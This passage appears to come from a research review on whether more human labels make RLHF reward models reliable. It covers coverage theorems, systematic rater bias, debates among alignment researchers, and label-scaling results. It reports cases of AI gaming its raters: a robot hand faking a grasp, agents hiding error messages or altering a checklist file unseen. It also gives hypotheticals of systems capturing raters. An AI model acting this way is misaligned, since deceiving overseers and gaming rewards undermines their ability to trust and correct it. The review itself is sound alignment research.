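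Their unfavourable result concerns the worst possible policy, which has a regret of 1 and always takes the same action in the same situation. The training distribution is unsafe if this policy's situations and actions make up no more than ε/(1 + C) of it. C depends on the task, the penalty and L, but not on the training distribution. If C were 9, a share of one-tenth of ε would be low enough. A strong penalty can make C large, but never infinite. The reward model then has to overrate the bad policy by more to outweigh the penalty, so the policy has to be rarer in the data for the average error to stay low.

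Another theorem covers standard RLHF, in which raters compare outputs from the starting policy and developers penalise KL divergence from it. The training distribution is unsafe if, for every prompt, the starting policy gives at least one bad answer a low enough probability. Fluri expects language models to meet this condition, because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

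A KL penalty protects against these rare answers, but the protection grows slowly as answers become rarer. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose all answers but one have the same score. If the remaining answer started with a probability of one in a million, it needs a score 13.8λ higher than the rest to make up half of the policy's outputs. If it started at one in a trillion, it needs a score 27.6λ higher. The scoring error needed has only doubled, while the answer has become a million times rarer in the labelled data, so the error adds much less to the average error.

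This arithmetic assumes that the reward model's scores can go as high as necessary. If all scores lay within a range of 10λ, no answer could become more than about 22,000 times more likely, so the one-in-a-million answer could make up at most about 2% of outputs. A large group of overrated answers could still together make up most of the outputs. A later section covers how well such penalties work in practice.

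### Whether training would choose a bad reward model

The main objection to these theorems is that they describe worst cases. A distribution counts as unsafe if one dangerous reward model fits the labels, even if training is very unlikely to produce that model. Fluri concedes this, notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures have this cause. Fluri suggests that the theorems might explain why developers find it so hard to eliminate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes uses.

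Fluri also suggests that the RLHF theorem partly answers the objection, because it deals with a specific training method. The theorem accounts for the comparisons and the KL penalty, but it covers every reward model with a low enough error, so it doesn't determine which of them a neural network would learn.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), from Dovetail Research, has the same limitation. It represents states of the world as points in a continuous space and assumes that training keeps a learned value function close to the human one at all but a small fraction of sampled points. However strict this requirement is, some function meets it but has its highest value at the state that people consider worst. The paper constructs one by adding a thin spike at that state. The spike can be arbitrarily narrow in a continuous space, so no error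 above zero is small enough to be safe.

Their example with a finite number of states is a railway junction with two switches. People rate letting both trains go straight at 0.9, making one turn at 0.7 or 0.4, and making both turn at 0, because the trains would crash. A learned function that agrees about the first three states but gives the crash 1.0 is wrong about only one state in four. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and a single error of this kind would be almost impossible to find by sampling.

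One of their results gives some support to Tyre's idea that training only has to bound a volume. If values can't exceed 1 and people consider many states perfect, overrating one terrible state can only tie it with the perfect ones. For disaster to be certain, the learned function must also underrate every perfect state. If a tenth of all states are perfect, it must be wrong about more than a tenth of all states. A function with fewer errors could still lead to disaster, because a system that is indifferent between the tied states might pick the terrible one.

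Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked function is "not particularly natural" and that they have shown only that such functions exist. One objection is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and a spike in exactly the wrong place is not simple. The researchers answer that simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, and that by changing the language they can make the probability of any given function as high or as low as they like. Whether networks avoid dangerous functions therefore depends on how networks learn, not on simplicity in the abstract.

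The optimists' reply depends on inductive bias, a training method's tendency to choose some functions over others that fit the labels equally well. The reply would succeed if training favoured reward models that score rare outputs by the same relevant features as common ones. Such a model would give a bomb recipe a low score even with cat emojis between the words, because it is still a bomb recipe. The reply would also succeed if training favoured reward models that give low scores to anything unfamiliar, though the policy would then miss unusual good answers.

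Whichever bias makes the reward function generalise beyond its labels has to hold for nearly every output the policy could find, because optimisation favours outputs that the reward function overrates. If each of a million rare styles had a one in 100,000 chance of being badly overrated, about ten would be, and a thorough search would need to find only one. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries ending in "pls halp" were one such style.

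Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a case where the inductive bias is right. The inputs are points in a high-dimensional space, but the true reward depends only on their position along one hidden direction. A small neural network trained on noisy scores first learns the direction and then fits the reward along it. They prove that, with enough samples, a fixed fraction of the network's first-layer neurons will very probably learn the direction. A label on one point is then informative about every other point at the same position along that direction, however much the points differ otherwise. In the chatbot example, the hidden direction would be harmfulness, and the style of the answer would be irrelevant.

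Coverage still matters here. The bound on how far the policy falls short applies only within a limited region, and it includes a term for how well the training data cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. Stronger optimisation also amplifies the remaining errors. For a reward that curves like a parabola at its peak, halving λ multiplies the part of the bound due to having too few labels by about 2.6, even if coverage stays the same. That part shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so offsetting the increase would take about 45 times as many labels. These figures describe an upper bound, so the actual effect may be smaller.

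A reward that depends on one direction also involves no trade-offs. When several features matter, a reward model can learn all of them and still weigh them wrongly. Cross and colleagues describe a system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. For any efficient compromise between the two, even one that completely sacrifices satisfaction for more meals, some reward function that values both ranks that compromise highest. Labels comparing ordinary evenings could establish how many meals a small drop in satisfaction is worth, but not whether the same rate should apply when every customer is miserable.

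## The view that more labels teach the rater's judgement, errors included

The theorems about coverage assume that every label is correct. Other critics expect the reward model to be wrong even with perfect coverage, where raters have labelled everything a policy might ever do. A label records what a rater approved of, so if raters predictably approve of the wrong thing, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will give it a high score.

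### A bias that survives unlimited labels

Suppose raters judge work by its true value but unknowingly add 2 points to anything that looks finished. Answer A has a true value of 3 and looks unfinished. Answer B has a true value of 2 and looks finished, so raters treat it as worth 4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1-point difference means raters prefer B 73% of the time. Without the bias, they would prefer A 73% of the time.

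With unlimited labels, a reward model learns the 73% exactly. Inverting the formula then gives B a score ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point, higher than A. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the general theorem behind this step. If raters see everything that happened and choose according to the formula, their choice probabilities determine the value of every possible course of events, up to a constant. When raters are right, this calculation recovers the correct reward. In the example, it includes the 2-point bonus in the reward, and more labels won't remove it.

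Small samples would pick the better answer, A, more often here. A single rater picks A 27% of the time. If nine raters vote, A wins about 6.5% of the time, and if 101 vote, it wins less than once in a million. A policy optimised against a reward model fitted to unlimited labels would give up almost 2 points of true value to make its work look finished.

### Learning koalas or learning the labelling process

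In the exchange about koalas described earlier, Wentworth argued that a model of the whole labelling process would predict labels better than a model of koalas, because it would also predict the labellers' mistakes.

Wentworth considered the extreme case of a system with unlimited computing power. It could simulate people and cameras at the level of physics and would not need the concept of a koala. Real systems use such concepts because the simulation takes too much computing power. Wentworth expected systems trained only to predict to stop using these concepts once they had enough computing power, and thought that nobody knew how much would be enough. Maxwell replied that developers needn't build a system that discards its concepts. Wentworth agreed, but said that they would then need some measure of success other than predictive accuracy.

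Yudkowsky applies a similar argument to human ratings in point 20 of the "List of Lethalities", a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes him as saying that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A compact error, such as "add 2 points if it looks finished", is easy for a network to learn and improves its predictions wherever it applies. Yudkowsky also locates the problem in the environment rather than in the optimiser. The errors are in the raters' answers, so a better learning algorithm would only find them sooner.

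Wentworth pointed out that point 20 describes what happens if a system learns and maximises human ratings perfectly, but doesn't establish that a system trained on labels would do that. Taken alone, it is compatible with a world in which developers show an AI many labelled examples of happy people, ask for more, and get what they wanted.

Tyre had called these errors biases. Wentworth disliked the word because it suggests data that is only slightly off, whereas ratings can be very far from what people want. Wentworth gave the example of a day at a theme park, where queues might take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory, so a rating given that evening would miss most of the boredom. The percentages are casual guesses, and overrating a day out does little harm.

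Wentworth relied on scenarios about far more capable systems for examples of catastrophic errors. A system whose target was a model of the rating process might arrange what a camera in the right place would see and neglect the rest of the world. It might even lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button.

Tyre objected that raters would strongly penalise any such act during training. Wentworth answered that a system with a detailed model of its own training could distinguish a simulated rater from the person whose rating counts. Training teaches the system not to harm the simulated rater because doing so lowers the rating, but pursuing a high rating would also give it a reason to capture the real one.

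Tyre then noticed that a good outcome requires an AI to generalise the right amount. From labels condemning stabbing, shooting and freezing people, it should learn that violating anyone's bodily autonomy is bad. An AI that generalised less might treat a knife with a different handle as a new case. If it generalised further, to "raters mark these things down", the labels would no longer protect people the raters couldn't see.

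### Predicting the rater or thinking like the rater

Christiano drew a similar distinction in 2015, using systems that label videos. One predicts which label a person would assign, while the other connects descriptions to videos directly, roughly as a person's brain does. The two give the same answers on ordinary videos of apples.

The two systems differ on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple". The first system may well answer "apple", since some people would take the money, but the second finds no apple in the video. If a powerful search used the first system to look for the videos most likely to get the label "apple", it would therefore find videos containing bribes and threats.

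Christiano thought that the outcome depends on what kind of simplicity the learning method favours. A search for the shortest program would tend to produce the predictor of human answers, while a search for small circuits would tend to produce the direct labeller. The difference is plausible because a short program can run indefinitely, so a few instructions could simulate a person through an enormous calculation, whereas a circuit needs components for every step it performs. Wentworth's point about computing power has the same basis.

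Neural networks aren't exactly either of these. In a later discussion, Christiano said that models already seemed to respond to quirks of the labelling process and could build simple models of it. Even so, Christiano thought some good generalisation was possible if people really try, putting the chance at no less than 25% or 50% when arguing with pessimists and no more than 50% or 75% when arguing with optimists. Another worry was that developers could not easily test which kind they had, because a system that aims at high ratings would look good for a long time.

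### A window that more labels can close

*Alignment By Default* describes a hopeful path in which a pretrained network predicts labels using its own concept of human values. The network would then use human values as a stand-in for the labelling process, which is itself a stand-in for human values. For this to happen, the labels must be good enough to select the concept but too poor to reveal the process. Wentworth calls this range of label quality a window.

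The earlier example shows how such a window could close. Suppose pretraining has supplied a concept of true value, and specifying the raters' bonus for finished-looking work takes another 100 bits. Suppose also that one labelled pair in a thousand resembles A and B, and that the bonus makes no difference to the rest. Including the bonus reduces the average training penalty by 0.46 on pairs like A and B, which is 0.00046 per label across the whole dataset. The extra 100 bits are equivalent to 69 units of penalty, so the bonus is worth learning after about 150,000 labels.

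If the raters were noisier, it would take more labels to make learning their error worthwhile. At twice the noise level, the saving on each relevant pair falls to 0.12, and the network needs about 570,000 labels. The numbers are invented, and networks don't literally weigh bits against penalties. But for any predictable error that has a description of fixed length, some number of labels is enough to make learning it worthwhile. Past that number, additional labels favour the rater's judgement over the goal.

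Wentworth put the chance of this path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Most training objectives would fail because even a little data would distinguish them from real human values. Developers might try several objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but that also selects for systems that only look good. Wentworth thought this deception, which needn't be intentional, was the main way the plan would fail.

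### Why random errors cancel

Zack M. Davis, who has written about these disputes as dialogues between a fictional optimist and pessimist, raised the objection that neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. Davis asked why biased ratings should then lead to disaster instead of slightly worse performance.

Davis had in mind the experiments in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled copies of images to correctly labelled collections. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still identified 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, another network trained with ten random labels for every correct one classified 85% of new photographs correctly.

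This works because random errors are spread over all the possible answers. Of every 101 labels for images of a 3, on average 11 were "3", counting random labels that happened to be right, and 10 were each other digit. The correct answer was only slightly more common than each wrong one, but that was sufficient with enough images. More noise meant more images were needed. The network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

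Theory supports the same conclusion. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as noisy data grows, provided the errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes and their rate is below (K − 1)/K for K classes. The error rate must therefore be below 90% for classifying ten digits and below 50% for choosing between two outputs.

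For preference labels, this means that careless raters do limited harm. Suppose unbiased raters would prefer A to B 73% of the time, but accidental slips reverse 40% of their choices. They would then choose A about 55% of the time. The reward model would underestimate A's lead as 0.18 instead of 1, but it would rank the two correctly once it had enough labels.

### Why predictable errors do not

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured particular wrong answers. They used twenty noisy labels for every correct one and made one wrong digit more and more common. Accuracy stayed about as high as with random noise until that digit was nearly as common as the right one. Wentworth read their graph as showing that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the two were tied, as choosing at random between the two most common labels would give. Wentworth expected accuracy to fall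 almost to zero if the wrong label became the most common.

Another participant in the discussion read the result as evidence against Yudkowsky, because labelling some 1s as 7s is an error with a short description, yet making it more common did little damage over most of the range. Wentworth replied that this is mostly an effect of the scoring. If 20% of the 1s are labelled "7", the network learns to give "7" a probability of about 20%, but the test counts only its top answer, which is still "1".

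A reward model has no such protection, because its scores depend on the proportion of raters who choose each output. If answer A had a true value of 5 rather than 3, biased raters would prefer it to B 73% of the time instead of 95%. Most would still be right, but the reward model would score A only 1 point above B instead of 3. That error could change the policy's behaviour whenever A's advantages trade off against something else.

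The label errors in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments also depended only on the digit, so every image of a 1 was equally likely to be mislabelled. Raters' systematic errors depend on features of the individual output, so wrong labels can be rare overall but still be the majority on some pairs. If one pair in a thousand has a better answer that looks unfinished and a worse one that looks finished, the bias may affect well under 1% of all labels, but on those pairs raters choose the worse answer 73% of the time.

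A commenter illustrated the difference between random and patterned errors with decks of cards. In a simplified version, every card in a deck should say 0, but a third of them say 1. If the wrong cards are in random places, the best prediction is always 0, which is right for every card in the correct deck. If every third card is wrong, the error rate in the training data is the same, but the best predictor learns the pattern and gets a third of the correct deck wrong.

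An OpenAI experiment on weak-to-strong generalisation tested something closer to the real problem. The researchers had a weak language model label examples, trained a stronger model on those labels, and compared the stronger model's answers with the correct ones. Wentworth estimated from the graphs that the weak model was right about 60% of the time on language tasks. The stronger model agreed with about 90% of the weak model's correct labels and about 70% of its incorrect ones.

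By these figures, the stronger model was wrong on about 34% of questions, somewhat fewer than its teacher. On 28% of questions, it gave the same wrong answer as the teacher. Wentworth attributed these shared mistakes to learning the teacher's errors. A critic answered that two similar models find some of the same questions hard and would share mistakes even if both had trained on correct answers. The 28% is therefore an upper limit on the harm from copying.

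The rest of the results could support either side. As the stronger model's computing power increased, it agreed with fewer of its weak teacher's mistakes, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of point 20 would predict. But when the researchers made the weak teacher's errors easy to predict, the stronger model copied them heavily. Capable models can apparently ignore a teacher's confusion more easily than a simple rule the teacher applies consistently, such as a rater's preference for work that looks finished.

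One suggested remedy is to stop training early, before the model learns the rater's mistakes. This works only if the model learns the task faster than it learns the mistakes. The remedy's proponent expected that on typical tasks early stopping could keep performance from falling, but that performance would still level off.

### What pretraining changes

Davis's second argument doesn't depend on errors cancelling. Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, and they seem to reason with human concepts rather than about the person giving the ratings. The robot hand that fooled its raters, by contrast, had learned from scratch by trial and error. Davis considered that failure real and would have been very nervous about building general AI that way.

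Wentworth, speaking as the fictional pessimist and without endorsing every word, replied that pretraining teaches a model about people, including how they are easily fooled, so it should make raters' mistakes easier to exploit. Davis asked why GPT-4 didn't then threaten or bribe its raters, since it could describe the strategy. When he had asked it how to get good ratings, it had listed incentives for mislabelling seventh out of eight suggestions.

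Wentworth's pessimist answered that bribes an AI can't pay don't work very well. Wentworth recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each participant had to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Only two people succeeded. One actually paid a dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. The errors to expect from current systems are similarly modest tricks, such as repeating a falsehood that raters believe or supplying impressive citations that nobody has time to check.

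The absence of bribes is weak evidence that a model doesn't exploit its raters' weaknesses. Davis expected some flattery, since training on people's approval makes a model more likely to tell them what they want to hear, but thought flattery far less frightening than threats. Neither side had measured how often a reward function learned from labels scores flattering answers above better ones.

Ordinary evaluations can miss these failures because they use the same kind of rater as the training did. For instance, Stiennon and colleagues could detect that their reward model overrated longer summaries because human judges rated those summaries lower than the model did. If the judges had overrated them too, the comparison would not have revealed the error. Exposing a rater's error requires a more reliable source of truth than the rater, such as a correct answer or information the rater couldn't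 see.

### The robot hand

The best-known physical example, a robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object, had such a view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the project, in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a rater less than an hour to make.

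Their system already used two of the remedies that optimists recommend. It kept collecting labels on the robot's latest behaviour, and it selected the pairs it was most uncertain about. Neither helps if raters confidently approve of the wrong thing. Raters rewarded the hand's trick because they had seen it on video, so it was not a rare output that nobody had labelled.

The developers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which improved the labels by making depth easier to judge. But they had to notice the trick first, and in a simulation they could find out where the hand really was.

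*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists later cases in which a mistaken belief led to the wrong reward. In one experiment, a simulated overseer could see that an agent had reached a goal but not whether the goal was a good diamond or a bad ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model made an unfinished checklist appear complete by altering a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge. Other language models misled human raters who lacked the time or skill to check answers and programs properly.

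### What raters cannot see

Lang and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of failure. The raters in their model choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula but see only part of what happened, so they judge each case by its average value over everything they think might have happened.

The researchers' main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one is worth 0. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked, and so values the log at 9. The rater gives a failed installation 0 if the error is visible, but 9 if the assistant hides the error, because the log then looks clean. The reward model learns these values accurately, so the assistant can gain 9 points by hiding a failure.

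The researchers prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, then even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers only the value that each course of events appears to the rater to have, up to a constant. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore the one that looks best to the rater. Their model assumes that raters choose more consistently than they do in reality, and the researchers expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

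Such a policy can raise its apparent value in two ways, which Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* explains through Emmons's childhood. His parents wanted the house clean, but he wanted to go out and play. Sweeping dirt under the couch would make the house look cleaner than it was. The researchers call this deceptive inflation, which means that the learned policy makes raters overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, and that its results look better to them.

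Emmons could also walk through the living room with a broom so that the parents would see the work being done, but walking past the television took longer and annoyed them. This is overjustification, in which a policy corrects an underestimate of its work but does the task worse in the process. The software assistant could similarly fill its log with unnecessary detail.

The main theorem is that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must do at least one of these things. The policy need not have any concept of the rater or intend to deceive anyone, so the theorem doesn't depend on the disputed claim that networks reason about raters. Trial and error is enough, because training reinforces whatever raters mistake for good work. The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors will be, which depends on how much raters miss and how optimistically they guess about what they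 missed.

The researchers describe one idealised exception. If raters knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about its effects, the apparent and true values would agree on average. For example, a rater who knew that the assistant hid every error would not take a clean log as evidence of success. Real raters rarely know a policy that well, especially while training is changing it.

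### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers know how raters go wrong, they can try to remove the error from the labels. In the first example, they would subtract 2 points from work that looks finished, which leaves A with 3 and B with 2. Any correction above 1 point would rank this pair correctly, so they don't need to know the exact size of the bonus.

Developers can't correct for a rater's errors using the labels alone. Raters who mistake a finished appearance for quality make exactly the same choices as raters who truly value that appearance equally highly. Lang and colleagues cite a result by Mindermann and Armstrong that no one can learn both what people value and how they choose from their choices without further assumptions. Developers need information about the rater from outside the labels, such as what the rater could see.

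Lang and colleagues then ask how much developers can learn from labels if they do know what raters believe in each situation. In some cases, the labels determine the true values up to a constant. In others, even unlimited labels leave an ambiguity, which can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results. In small proof-of-concept experiments, modelling the rater's limited view improved the trained policy's performance.

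Lang and Forré develop a more practical version of the idea. It is unrealistic to specify a probability for everything a rater thinks might have happened, so they describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. They assume that people value an outcome by adding up its features:

true value = sum of (amount of each feature present × what it is worth)

rater's score = sum of (amount the rater believes is present × what it is worth)

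Suppose a rater gives 5 points to a clip of the robot hand hovering in front of the ball. Ordinary training credits those points to hovering. If developers know that the rater believed the hand was holding the ball, the second formula implies that a grasp is worth 5. The first formula then gives 5 to a real grasp and 0 to hovering, so the mistaken label provides correct information about the goal.

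This fails when raters always believe that two features occur together. Suppose raters assume that every program that runs is also secure, and they score such programs at 6. Their labels determine only the combined value of running and being secure. Running might be worth 6 and security nothing, or each might be worth 3. An insecure program that runs would be worth 6 in the first case and 3 in the second, and more labels of the same kind couldn't show which is right. Labels for a few such programs would, if raters could see that they were insecure. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs about the examples they see span every combination of features that can really occur.

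Raters therefore don't have to judge every case correctly, provided that developers know what the raters believed and show them varied enough cases. But nobody has a full list of the features people care about, let alone a record of what each rater believed. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can replace the exact list if a linear formula translates it into the rater's own features in a way that matches the rater's beliefs. They propose looking for such a set inside large pretrained models, where researchers can already translate some of the internal activity into concepts people understand.

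Lang and Forré's proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work. It would use pretraining to model how raters produce their labels, well enough to detect when a rater has mistaken a hovering hand for a grasp. In Wentworth's window, by contrast, developers hope that the network won't learn that process.

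## How much each further label improves a reward model

Reward models usually keep improving as developers add labels, but each new label tends to help less than the last. Accuracy on held-out labels often rises by about the same amount each time the number of labels doubles. The gold reward that a policy can gain by optimising against the reward model grows about as slowly. One very large experiment found no improvement on questions of taste.

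### The first overoptimisation curves

Before 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimisation but had not measured it carefully, because that would have taken too many human labels. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, optimised policies against them, and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

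Two formulas fitted the gold reward well. In both, d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The researchers fitted α and β to each curve. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the losses from overoptimisation build up. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain disappears by d = 5. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would move to d = 5 and double in height.

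Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the result for 60,000. They attribute β mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training distribution, where critics of the optimistic view also expect reward models to fail.

The curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much more erratic. When the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, with a gold reward of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

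The researchers varied the number of comparisons, mostly using a reward model with 12 million parameters. More comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, as the optimistic view predicts. But below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A reward model that gives every output the same score has an average penalty of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686, while 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold reward, so the gain from 8,000 came from the new comparisons and not from extra training steps.

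Above that threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with additional labels. They did not reach it with far fewer labels than small ones, although Gao and colleagues warn that other results at OpenAI contradicted this.

α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, so the researchers could predict the peak for a new size. They offered no formula for how the number of labels affected α and β, and wrote that these effects were "not as cleanly described".

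### What ten times more labels buys

Earlier in 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had published a formula for something easier to measure, accuracy on held-out labels. At Anthropic, they had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these choices. Each model saw every comparison only once, so its accuracy partway through training also indicated what a smaller dataset would have achieved. The results roughly fitted:

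accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A reward model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 80,000 comparisons, would therefore predict 72% of choices correctly.

The predicted gain from more labels depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper does not state. If the logarithm is natural, ten times as many labels would add 3.5 percentage points and twice as many would add 1.0. If it is base 10, the gains would be 1.5 and 0.45 points.

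The formula probably uses natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning and agree with an earlier estimate. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1% in accuracy for each doubling of their summary comparisons. This is only a loose check, because when Bai and colleagues trained on those same comparisons, their results did not fit the formula. Accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model had generated the data.

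If the logarithms are natural, doubling the labels helps as much as making the reward model about 4.4 times larger. Raising accuracy from 72% to 80% would take about 200 times as many labels, or more than 16 million. The formula must fail at some point, since raters' inconsistency limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. They agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model, perhaps because it had averaged out some of the crowdworkers' mistakes.

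The gain per doubling also varies between datasets. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each doubling raised accuracy by an average of 2.4–4.7%, depending on the model. On all four datasets, the largest models gained the least from each doubling, perhaps because pretraining had already taught them much of what the labels contained.

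Results were worse on RewardBench, a broader test that includes tasks unlike those in the training data. For most datasets and most tasks, adding data did not improve the score and sometimes lowered it. Ten thousand comparisons from SafeRLHF worked better than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. A section below covers such transfer between domains.

A curve can also flatten because the model is too small to use more labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports results for a language model with only 125 million parameters. Its average accuracy on human labels was 60.4% when trained on 10% of the available data and 64.8% when trained on 30%, but then levelled off, at 65.6% with 40% of the data and 64.9% with 50%. By contrast, Shen and colleagues note that the developers of the much larger Llama 2 still saw improvements at 2.9 million comparisons.

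### Fifteen million forum votes

Few developers can pay for tens of millions of human labels. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead used votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, then measured each model's average penalty on twelve sets of comparisons from other sources. The results followed a different pattern for each of three kinds of test.

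The clearest gains were in detecting deceptive features, where the worse answer reads well but contains a planted factual error, leaves something out or answers a different question. The penalty fell steadily at every model size, following a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same proportion. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models may be vulnerable to such answers partly because they were trained on too little data. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, because policies often exploit reward models by producing answers that only look good.

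On questions with objectively correct answers, more data helped only if the model was large enough. The six tests covered programming, mathematics, general and scientific knowledge, and following instructions. The smallest model improved on none. The model with 7 billion parameters improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder tests, including one on science. The largest model improved on all six. Presumably, a model can't learn from votes to score correct proofs higher until it can distinguish them from incorrect ones.

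For subjective preferences, the researchers found no trend. They used three sets of labels, which came from ordinary users of a chatbot comparison site, trained raters and GPT-4. At every model size, the penalty soon stopped falling, and in some cases it rose.

Wang and colleagues think the reward model rewarded a different style from the one the test raters preferred. Early in training, the reward model correctly judged 82% of the Stack Exchange pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more training, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose steadily. The model had started with a crude rule that longer is better, and more labels of the same kind corrected it. More labels might also have corrected the summariser's bias towards length.

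But many chatbot users favour long answers with headings and lists, as does GPT-4 when used as a judge. A reward model that relies less on length may therefore predict their choices less well, even if it is better at judging everything else. To test this, the researchers added the best-fitting bonus for length and formatting to each reward model's scores. The largest model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter model, except on GPT-4's judgements, where it was still slightly behind.

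Adjusting for style did not make more training data help, however, and Wang and colleagues call this an open question. They suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the test raters also disagree about things other than style. The results with labels from trained raters suggest that this is right, because adjusting for style made almost no difference with those labels, and the penalty on them still didn't fall with more data.

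In another experiment, the researchers had the reward models choose the best of 256 answers from a language model, and two automated judges scored the choices. Arena Hard, which is instructed to value concise answers, gave the largest reward model's choices increasingly high scores until the model had trained on about 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval, which has no such instruction and tends to favour length, scored them highest after only 600,000 pairs. The additional labels had moved the reward model closer to the preferences of Stack Exchange voters, which Arena Hard's scoring matched better than AlpacaEval's did.

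The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. This happened in a single training run, but extending the curve from the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted it.

The forum votes also partly replaced labels from raters. The researchers trained two reward models on about 7,000 human comparisons, one starting from an ordinary language model with 72 billion parameters and the other from the forum-trained version. On a programming test, the first scored 60.8% and the second 69.3%. With a different collection of about 800,000 comparisons, the scores were 72.2% and 73.5%. Relevant earlier training helped more when labels were scarce, which is consistent with the optimists' argument about pretraining.

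### Why labels differ in value

These curves count all labels equally, although some improve a reward model more than others. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers at Skywork AI collected tens of millions of comparisons, mostly with labels that nobody had checked. In an early experiment, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve the reward model they had started with. When human raters and language models filtered the comparisons first, adding more kept helping. About 290,000 examples from a curated mixture of 16 million were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

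The researchers also took the comparisons that their checks had rejected, reversed the labels and added them back. This improved the reward model further, which means that many of the rejected labels must have been wrong, not just uninformative. Without the filtering, the flat curve would have looked like evidence that more data had stopped improving reward models.

Random mistakes alone are unlikely to explain that flat curve. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random in each of their four collections, and reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The unchecked labels may have contained predictable mistakes or reflected different standards from those of the benchmarks.

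Giving raters better information also made their labels more useful. In one of Skywork's experiments, the starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. When raters checked comparisons using only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines, search engines and advanced language models, it rose by 3.2 points. This fits the previous section's argument that raters' mistakes depend on what they can see.

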